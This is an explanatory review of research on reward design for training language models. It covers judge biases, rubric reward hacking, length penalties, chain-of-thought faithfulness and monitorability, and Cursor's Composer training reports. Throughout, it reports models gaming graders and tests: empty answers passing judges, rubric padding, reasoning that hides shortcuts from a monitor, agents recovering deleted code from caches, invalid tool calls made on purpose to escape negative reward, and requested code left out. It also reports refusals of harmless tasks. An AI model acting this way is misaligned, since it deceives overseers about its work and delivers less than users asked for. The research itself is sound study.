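When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* reports an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic judges and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. Presenting the responses in random order stops this bias from favouring one of them on average, but the bias still makes individual verdicts less reliable.

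### High scores for empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that exposed a fault in the judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The responses of the model being trained shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and stop. The judge was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer, but it kept marking these openings as correct.

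Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Three of them are shown here, with the share that each judge accepted as correct on a set covering many subjects:

| Judge | A colon | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
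| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the stronger ones already did far better on this set. But a step cost makes even occasional errors more dangerous. Suppose a verdict of "correct" earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.001. With the Qwen judge, writing only "Solution" earns about 0.69 on average, while a real 500-token solution earns at most 0.50.

Having the judge reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably stop it from accepting empty responses. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, and retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all wrong. After training on these and 160,000 ordinary examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the empty responses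 and still agreed closely with human graders on normal ones.

### What happens over a long training run

Testing a judge on ordinary responses can understate its faults, because training on its grades makes whatever it overrates more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

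Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. In an accuracy test on responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited a criterion in only 10% of medical cases and 20% of science cases.

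The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training. The medical model's HealthBench score, however, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- The response met only part of a criterion.
- The judge inferred something that the response never stated.
- The judge accepted a related point in place of the required one.

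Both judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without outside judges. They have the trained model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same text becomes when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

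A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits criteria. When outside judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while conciseness fell by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent.

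*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the verdicts. It reports how the reward changed when the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were put in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

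The trained model's behaviour fits these incentives. Its answers were four times as long as before training, and its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters without meeting either of the doctors' criteria. More than half of the total loss of appropriateness occurred in the first 50 of 300 steps. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness about the same, at 27.1. A step cost alone is therefore unlikely to fix a reward like this, because a shorter answer can still consist of content that earns points easily.

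The two explanations are compatible. Changing only the aggregation recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria could account for much of the rest. The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### Gates and ranks

Judges can be fooled, so a program should check whatever it can, including length, layout and exact answers. Programs can be fooled too, as with the earlier response of five bare numbers, so a judge may still have to assess whether an answer is good.

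For the criteria that need a judge, one remedy is to make the essential ones a gate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which sorts a rubric into two to five groups, each for one stage of the task. A group earns its full weight if the response meets every criterion in it and nothing otherwise:

R = Σ (group weight × product of the verdicts in the group) / Σ (group weights)

Suppose a group has three criteria, each with a weight of 1, and a model meets them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. In a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by ten percentage points adds 0.1 before dividing by the total weight. In a gate with independent verdicts, raising the lowest rate by ten points adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.24, while raising one of the others adds only 0.05. The gate therefore puts most of the incentive on the criterion that the model usually misses.

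Each group of criteria also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. This method scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3 and 35.1, so a strict gate isn't essential. It seems more important that single criteria no longer earn points on their own. Putting the whole rubric into one gate worked about as well for appropriateness, but coverage was lower, and in about two-thirds of rollout groups every rollout received the same reward. No version came close to the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness, probably because the scores for each group of criteria are still added together and extra material still earns reward.

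Another approach is to trust the order of the judge's scores but not the distances between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantage with one that depends only on rank:

advantage = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of rollouts in the group. The best always gets +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them. Suppose four responses score 7.2, 7.1, 7.0 and 2.0. GRPO gives the first three almost the same advantage, between +0.53 and +0.62, and the last −1.73. GOPO gives +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. One very low score no longer hides the differences among the rest, but if those differences are noise, GOPO magnifies it.

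Choi and colleagues tested GOPO on summaries, chat and instruction following, using trained reward models rather than judges with rubrics. GPT-5 preferred Qwen3-8B trained with GOPO to the same model trained with GRPO in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of that speed may come from larger updates, since with eight rollouts its average squared advantage is 1.7 times as large as GRPO's.

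GOPO can't correct a judge that ranks a padded answer first. Its formula also assumes distinct ranks, while yes-or-no rubrics produce many ties. If a reward includes a step cost, its weight λ matters only where it changes the order of the responses. The size of λ therefore makes no difference among equally good responses, as under GRPO.

### A tool-using agent with three reward terms

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, combined a judge, a program check and a length penalty in one reward. Their method, MOSAIC, trains agents to plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then either use a tool or refuse. The reward is

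R = (judge score, 0 to 3) + (format score, 0 to 2) − (length penalty)

The judge compares whole attempts in pairs and chooses the safer and more appropriate one. With four attempts per task, each attempt takes part in three comparisons and earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. This method also uses only the judge's ordering, but it ranks attempts on the judge's term alone, so a win always has the same value relative to the other terms. The number of comparisons rises from six for four attempts to 120 for 16.

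A program computes the format score from the syntax of the output. The length penalty applies to each turn of L tokens:

max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

An 800-token turn therefore loses one point, as much as it would for losing a comparison. Turns of up to 400 tokens carry no penalty, so GRPO can't magnify small differences in length between short attempts. But the penalty doesn't depend on the number of turns, so an agent can avoid it by splitting 800 tokens into two turns of 400.

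Agarwal and colleagues trained three models and tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. Each cell gives the result before and after training:

| Model | Tokens per turn, harmless tasks | Safety-check tokens per turn, harmful tasks | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 124 → 182 | 17 → 37 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
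| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1,172 → 262 | 88 → 0 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 230 → 175 | 57 → 81 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

The changes in length follow the penalty closely. Only Qwen3 averaged more than 400 tokens per turn at the start. Qwen2.5 was below the threshold, so its turns could grow without penalty, and they did. A turn of 1,172 tokens loses 1.9 points, so the shorter of two attempts could lose nearly two comparisons and still have an equal score. On a separate benchmark, Qwen3 also went from completing 44% of harmless tasks to 85%, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to fewer unproductive loops of reasoning.

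Qwen2.5 was trained again with a judge that saw one attempt at a time, to test the value of comparing attempts in pairs. This model refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the model trained with pairwise comparisons, and hidden or injected instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 42%. But the single-attempt judge could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", and a finer score, such as a ten-point rating, might have closed some of the gap.

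The judge was also biased towards the attempt shown first, choosing it in about 60% of comparisons in one training run. Agarwal and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias added noise without favouring particular attempts. They let the judge read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and report that this improved training. However, the agent could then raise its score by writing reassuring reasoning instead of acting more safely.

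Qwen3 almost entirely stopped writing safety checks, using them on only 0.1% of turns. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the model's rigid style of internal reasoning. The reward may also explain the change, because omitting the optional check did not lower the format score, while writing it used tokens that could push a turn over the length limit. Refusals of harmful tasks still rose slightly, so the model may have moved the check into its ordinary reasoning. A run without the length penalty would help show whether the penalty caused the change.

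## Behaviour tests of models trained with a length penalty

A model trained with a length penalty may write less because it has cut padding, or because it has switched to a less careful method that happens to work on the benchmark. Token counts and accuracy scores can't distinguish between the two, so behaviour tests check for such changes by giving the trained model tasks its training did not cover.

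A 2026 study published on the online forum LessWrong ran several tests of this kind on Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. The researchers trained both models on maths with Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalises length only in correct answers. Like Arora and Zanette, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For Qwen3-4B, they used about 2,400 problems with eight rollouts each and updated only a small set of added parameters. The penalty counted all tokens in both the chain of thought and the final answer.

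As a control, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B the same way, but with the penalty strength α set to zero. They also checked that accuracy on AIME 2025 had not fallen, though with 30 problems and one attempt at each, this check could detect only a large drop. In the strongest run, Qwen3-4B's output shrank to about 15% of its original length.

### Skipped checks and missing code

In one test, the model was asked how many spelling errors there were in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained a single misspelling, "independant". Before training, Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts by reciting the text and checking each word. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it answered correctly in 84 of 100. In half of the 16 wrong attempts, the model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. The number of other wrong attempts, eight, is close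 to the six before training, so this shortcut accounts for most of the decline.

The model chose its method at the start of the chain of thought, so the penalty had changed its plan, not just shortened its later reasoning. The model could still do the careful check, and it went back to checking each word when the researchers asked it to work step by step.

This shortcut would have earned no reward on the spelling task itself, because checking by paragraph led to a wrong answer. The model probably learned from maths problems to prefer shorter methods, then applied that preference to a task where a shorter method fails. Gating the penalty on correctness therefore protects accuracy only on tasks that resemble the training problems.

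A fall of ten points in 100 attempts is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The test also used only one text with one error. It compared the penalised model with the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the change could come from the maths training rather than the penalty.

A second test used programming tasks from the Aider refactoring benchmark. In each task, the model received the code for a class and had to turn one of its methods into a standalone function, update any code that called the method, and return the full working code. The researchers ran each task 50 times with three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, the control, and their most compressed model, which they had trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and 60 more at α = 0.6.

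On two of the tasks, the compressed model did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out all the methods after that point. None of those methods needed changes, so the researchers reordered the code to put a method that did need editing near the end. The compressed model's performance then recovered fully.

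The researchers regard this as a mild form of laziness, because the model made every edit that required thought and left out only existing text. But the prompt had asked for the full code, and a user who replaced the old file with the model's answer would lose working methods. A step cost puts this kind of instruction most at risk, since copying takes many tokens and adds nothing to the solution. An LLM judge that read the chain of thought could not detect that the model was going to leave code out.

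### Refusals and ordinary chat

The researchers also gave their two models and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. An LLM judge sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusals with an explanation, and terse refusals. Under the penalty, all three models gave more terse refusals and fewer explained ones. Based on the reported margins, terse refusals rose by roughly five percentage points for Qwen3-4B, eight for the DeepSeek model and three for Nemotron. Compliance changed little and in no consistent direction. An explained refusal may be more useful than a terse one to someone who asked for a legitimate reason.

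A judge compared the penalised Qwen3-4B with the control on 100 real user prompts from WildBench, a set of chat conversations. It found similar rates of confident false statements, wavering, hostile tone, and answers with too much or too little information in both models. But a test of 100 prompts could easily miss an increase in a fault from 5% to 10% of answers.

### Does the chain of thought admit what drove the answer?

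A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness matters because developers read chains of thought to find out whether a model is cheating or giving in to outside influence. A length penalty could make a model leave out evidence of either to save tokens.

In the usual test, the model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The test measures the share of these switches for which the chain of thought cites the hint as a reason for the answer.

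Arora and Zanette ran such a test on DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and found that faithfulness fell under their length penalty. The LessWrong researchers found that faithfulness rose, both in the models they trained and in Arora and Zanette's models. The results differ mainly because the two groups counted different responses as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched the chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The LessWrong researchers used an LLM judge and counted only responses that gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

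An invented example shows how both results can come from the same responses. Suppose that a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions before training and on 100 after it:

| What the chain of thought does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the hint | 20 | 40 |
| Mentions the hint but professes to reason independently | 50 | 15 |
| Gives the hint as a reason | 30 | 45 |

Faithfulness falls from 80% to 60% if any mention of the hint counts, but rises from 30% to 45% if only stated reliance counts. The middle row is disputed because a model that notes the professor's view, promises to think for itself and then picks the professor's option has revealed the hint but denied its influence. Any mention would help a monitor looking for suspicious inputs, but someone who takes the stated reasons at face value would be misled.

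The position of the hint also affects the results. When the LessWrong researchers counted mentions, as Arora and Zanette had, their results matched the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model. They had to try several positions to get this match, because hints at the start, middle and end of the prompt gave quite different rates. They used the middle for their main tests, partly because it made the models switch most often. A change in faithfulness measured with one hint in one position may therefore not hold for other hints or positions.

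The researchers checked whether faithfulness rose only because shorter chains of thought tend to be more faithful. They used the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness rate at each length to calculate what its average would be if its responses were as short as the trained model's. The difference in length accounted for about 41% of the increase under the strongest penalty. The remaining 59% appeared between responses of equal length, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for it. Correct maths solutions contain no hints to admit to, so the training did not reward admitting them.

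They also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input, then reversed the question to allow for a general tendency to say yes. When the original chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalised models were more likely than the original models to acknowledge its influence. This held even when both were given the same chain of thought, so the difference didn't come only from what each had written earlier.

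Both sides of the dispute share a weakness. Each model is scored only on the questions where it switched its answer, and training can change which questions those are. If a penalised model stops switching on questions where it used to switch without disclosing the hint's influence, its faithfulness rate rises even though it discloses that influence no more often on the remaining questions.

### Predicting the model and catching outside influence

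In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of controlling response length through training on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed limit during training, so a response that hasn't reached its answer by then earns no reward. L1 puts a token target in the prompt and lowers the reward when the response is longer or shorter than the target. The third method, the length reward from *Kimi k1.5*, compares each response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same problem. They trained all the models on competition maths.

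Their measure of faithfulness is how well the chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Three other language models act as observers. They see the model's answer about one patient, for example, and predict its answer about a similar patient, first without the chain of thought and then with it. The score is

(accuracy with the chain of thought − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

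If the observers are right 60% of the time without the chain of thought and 75% with it, the score is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. L1 counts as three settings for each model, because a user can choose the target. Across the resulting 15 combinations of model and method, the score fell significantly in 11. These three show the range:

| Model and method | Reduction in reasoning length | Score before | Score after |
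|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, *Kimi k1.5* reward | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, *Kimi k1.5* reward | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the losses came from less consistent answers, not from missing information. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, an observer can predict its answer at most 60% of the time, however good the explanation. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each question ten times, changes in the score correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

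The clearest case is a task in which models predict diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and in its chain of thought it named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. In its chain of thought it still presented a prediabetic glucose level as the main risk, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. The faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

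On other data, training made answers more consistent and the score rose. Each model is compared with itself before training, so the maths training rather than the length penalty may have caused some of these changes.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, which is whether a second model can detect from the chain of thought alone that something in the prompt changed the answer. Their score combines how often this monitor detects real influence with how often it avoids false alarms. When the influence was a user's political or personal preferences, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The trained models were also no more likely than the originals to tailor their answers to the user.

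The results were worse on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a sentence saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most settings lost 0.1 or less, but with L1's lowest target, 512 tokens, every model lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Because the three L1 settings differ only in the target in the prompt, the same trained model could be easy or hard to monitor depending on the length the user asked for. The loss tracked how far the reasoning had shrunk from its original length, not its absolute length.

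The chains of thought hid the cue's influence in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the cued answer, the share that did not mention the cue rose from 6% to 40% with the lowest target. For Qwen3-4B, the share that mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count these Qwen3-4B responses as faithful, but a test of stated reliance on the cue would not.

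This result suggests that the earlier dispute is not purely about definitions. In the LessWrong study, stated reliance on hints rose under a length penalty, while here it fell under heavy compression. Stronger compression is unlikely to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B's output shrank by up to 85% in the LessWrong study. The penalties, questions and cues also differed, any of which could matter. Earlier studies disagree too. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect of a length penalty on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty above a fixed length reduced it in toy tasks. It remains unsettled whether length penalties generally make chains of thought less honest.

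### Brevity spreads to other tasks

In all these tests, training on maths changed behaviour elsewhere. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, measured how far brevity spreads. Their penalty applies only when all eight rollouts on a problem are correct, and only to those longer than the group's median. The longest loses a full point, which cancels its reward for being correct. They trained MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, on maths alone and then tested it on other subjects:

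| Test | Change in length | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | −31.7% | −1.7 |
| MATH-500 | −41.6% | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | −33.4% | +1.1 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −22.1% | −1.3 |

Responses shrank by at least a fifth on every test. The programming score rose mostly because answers that had previously run past the length limit now fit within it, so the gain does not show that the model programs better. The small gain on IFEval suggests that shorter responses did not weaken instruction following in general. However, IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, and few of them require as much text as copying out a whole class.

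The penalty shortened agents' work as well as single answers. Li and colleagues applied it to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, as it used tools to fix software problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the average attempt fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200 (67%) and from 96 rounds of tool use to 46 (52%). The share of issues fixed fell only from 72.1% to 70.3%. The penalty was based on tokens, not rounds, but each round uses tokens, so taking fewer rounds was one way to reduce the penalty. The remaining rounds were also about a third shorter.

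In a separate run, training on maths, code and logic without tools cut the agent's rounds by 13%. SWE-bench Verified checks only whether the final code passes its tests, so we can't tell from it whether the agent dropped useless rounds or useful checks that happened not to matter on these issues.

Compression also made another model's reasoning telegraphic, with fragments in place of sentences and fewer words such as "but" and "however". Further training on correctness alone largely restored its normal style, but also most of its original length. MiMo-7B's reasoning, for example, ended within 3% of its original length after 20 steps of compression and 90 steps of correctness training.

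When compression went on too long, every model ended up giving wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. The model may be carrying its short answers over from easy problems to hard ones. Once every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the advantages are zero and nothing pushes the model back towards reasoning. This may be a better explanation than Li and colleagues' argument that the model learns to fail on purpose to avoid the length penalty, because under their formula a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one.

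Researchers still poorly understand why a habit learned on one task appears on another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help explain effects such as the unexpected rise in faithfulness.

### Which text the penalty reads

A length penalty lowers the reward for extra tokens regardless of their content. Training pressure that depends on the content of the reasoning can affect honesty more directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run that applied the pressure directly to the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way can earn more reward if it stops mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning but keeps taking them.

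*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures for this run, which was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left 46 unmentioned. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen less talk of shortcuts and might have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the change came from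 the pressure on the reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The result also agrees with a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, in which models penalised for revealing reward hacking in their reasoning kept doing it but learned to hide it.

The same concern applies to Agarwal and colleagues' safety judge, which also read the chain of thought. Hiding the reasoning from such a judge would remove the model's incentive to write reassuring text, but the judge could no longer use the reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

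A step cost requires choosing which tokens to count. Li and colleagues count the whole response, because a model penalised only for its chain of thought could move its reasoning into the final answer. But counting the final answer also penalises text that the user asked for, and in the LessWrong study the compressed model left out code it had been told to return. An allowance of unpenalised tokens for requested text would ease this conflict. The unit of measurement can also create loopholes. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment, the penalty counted words, and models learned to reason in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words.

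## What developers report about deployed models

Most of the training experiments above used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some companies that train far larger models for their products also describe the rewards they used. These reports can establish that a company used a reward term and that its staff noticed a behaviour during training. To show that the term caused the behaviour, the company would also have to train a copy without the term and publish the result, and large training runs are expensive to repeat.

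### Composer 2's curved penalty

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, gives an unusually specific account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer 2 is a coding agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, by training it further on code and then applying reinforcement learning in simulated editor sessions. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and how well it follows software engineering principles. Cursor also rewards good coding style and communication, penalises poor tool calls, and adds a length penalty:

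C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted combination of six quantities: thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. The settings k and q control the curvature. Differentiating C lowers the exponent by one and cancels the factors k and (1 − q), so the cost of a little more work is

dC/dx = (1 + kx)^(−q)

If q is zero, every unit costs the same, as with an ordinary step cost. If q is positive, each unit costs less than the one before. With k = 1 and q = 0.5:

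| Work so far (x) | Total penalty | Cost per further unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

A constant rate of 0.18 would give the same total at x = 99 but only 0.55 at x = 3. The curve therefore penalises short jobs much more heavily, relative to long ones, than a constant rate would. Cursor's reason is that users notice extra effort more on a task that needs a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds.

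The effect on hard tasks depends on the weight of the penalty. Consider the easy and hard tasks from the section on fixed step costs, with one unit of x per step and a correct answer worth 1. A weight of 0.049 on the curved penalty gives the same best length on the easy task as a constant rate of 0.01:

| Task | Constant rate | Curved penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = 10) | 23 steps, 90% success | 23 steps, 90% success |
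| Hard (τ = 50) | 35 steps, 50% success | 56 steps, 68% success |

The curve makes it worthwhile to work longer on the hard task, as Cursor intended, but it also weakens the incentive to start, because the first steps are penalised most. An attempt that stops before about 29 steps has a lower expected reward than an immediate answer. The best length earns only 0.03 more than giving up, compared with 0.15 at the constant rate. Doubling the weight makes giving up the best choice on the hard task, as doubling a constant rate does.

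Setting q above 1 would reduce this risk, because the total penalty could then never exceed 1/(k(q − 1)). If that limit, multiplied by the penalty's weight, were well below the value of a correct answer, even a very long solution would be worth finding. Cursor does not publish k, q or any of the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how many tool calls a correct answer is worth.

Like Dr. GRPO, Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. It explains that the division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every rollout is equally correct. This choice determines whether the curve has its intended effect. If one pair of correct rollouts takes 3 and 8 units and another takes 99 and 104, the curve above penalises the five extra units by 2.0 in the first pair and 0.49 in the second. With the division, the advantages would be +1 and −1 in both pairs, so the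 curve would make no difference.

Cursor also uses the number of turns and thinking tokens as signs of difficulty, so that it can train more often on hard tasks later in the run. A length penalty could interfere with this selection. If the penalty taught the model to give up quickly on hard tasks, the short attempts would make those tasks look easy.

### Behaviours with several possible causes

Cursor credits its length penalties with teaching the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This is plausible, because the formula rewards parallel calls. If each call and each turn counts as one unit, reading six files one at a time takes 12 units, while reading them all in one turn takes seven. However, Cursor reports no run without the penalty. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says that the full report includes ablations, which are tests that change one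 part of the training at a time. The report's comparisons cover things such as the amount of pretraining and how the agent summarises its earlier work, not the length penalty.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also describes three unwanted behaviours without isolating their causes. The length penalty could have contributed to each of them:

- **Reasoning in code comments:** The model began to write long chains of thought in comments. This would reduce the penalty if tokens in a tool call, such as a file edit, had a lower weight than thinking tokens. If the weights were equal, moving the reasoning would save nothing.
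- **Using only the terminal:** A single terminal command can search, read and edit several files, so using the terminal for everything could reduce the number of calls. The model might also have been more familiar with terminal commands than with Cursor's own tools.
- **Unfinished to-do lists:** Ticking off an item takes a tool call and does not improve the code. But creating the list also takes a call, so the penalty alone can't explain why the model wrote lists and then abandoned them.

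Cursor penalises the abandoned lists directly. It also monitors training for new behaviours and occasionally adds a reward term to correct one, so the composite reward can change during a run. This makes it even harder to trace a behaviour in the finished model to a single reward weight.

On CursorBench, a test built from Cursor engineers' own sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Its attempts were about as long as those of other leading models, and Cursor bases its claim of greater efficiency mainly on the model's lower cost per task. That cost depends on model size and pricing as well as length, so it is weak evidence of the penalty's effect. Cursor also tests instruction following, code quality and unrequested edits, but the report doesn't include those scores, so readers can't tell whether the pressure to be quick made the model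 skip instructions.

### Composer 2.5 and feedback from users

For the next version, Cursor changed how it corrects small faults. A long attempt can contain hundreds of tool calls, and one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Even if a penalty lowers the reward noticeably, the resulting advantage applies to every token, so training discourages the valid calls along with the bad one.

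Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local method. The training software inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the bad tool call and a higher one to a valid replacement. For that turn only, training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint towards those it assigns with it. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. It no longer has to set a penalty for such faults in the total reward, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the hints relative to the main reward.

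Cursor also reports better "effort calibration" but doesn't explain how it achieved this or mention the length penalty in the announcement. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5 followed the Composer 2 recipe, so the curved penalty probably remained. The article also cites tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Composer 2.5 third on its coding agent index and second on both time and cost per task. These rankings support Cursor's claim that the agent is efficient, but they don't show how much the penalty contributed compared with the new feedback method, the 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks or the speed of Cursor's servers.

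The synthetic tasks exposed a weakness in the correctness term. In one type, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and asks the agent to rebuild it, with tests to check the result. One agent found a leftover type-checking cache and extracted a deleted function's signature from it. Another reconstructed a third-party programming interface by decompiling Java code. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools. Changing the weight on style or length would not reliably prevent them, because they can still earn the full reward for correctness.

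Cursor also trains on real users' reactions, such as whether they keep the agent's edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report an A/B test of this method on Composer 1.5. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Because some users received the updated model while others did not, this is better evidence than a comparison of successive releases. However, the test covered the whole update, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any single reward term.

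In two cases, Jackson and colleagues traced an unwanted behaviour to a specific flaw in the reward. In one, the training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, since a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%, even if the request is clear. Cursor found that the editing rate would have dropped sharply without a correction, so it changed the reward to stabilise the rate. Both habits are ways of giving up that don't look like short answers, so a developer who monitored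 only length and accuracy could miss them.

### Thought compression in Muse Spark

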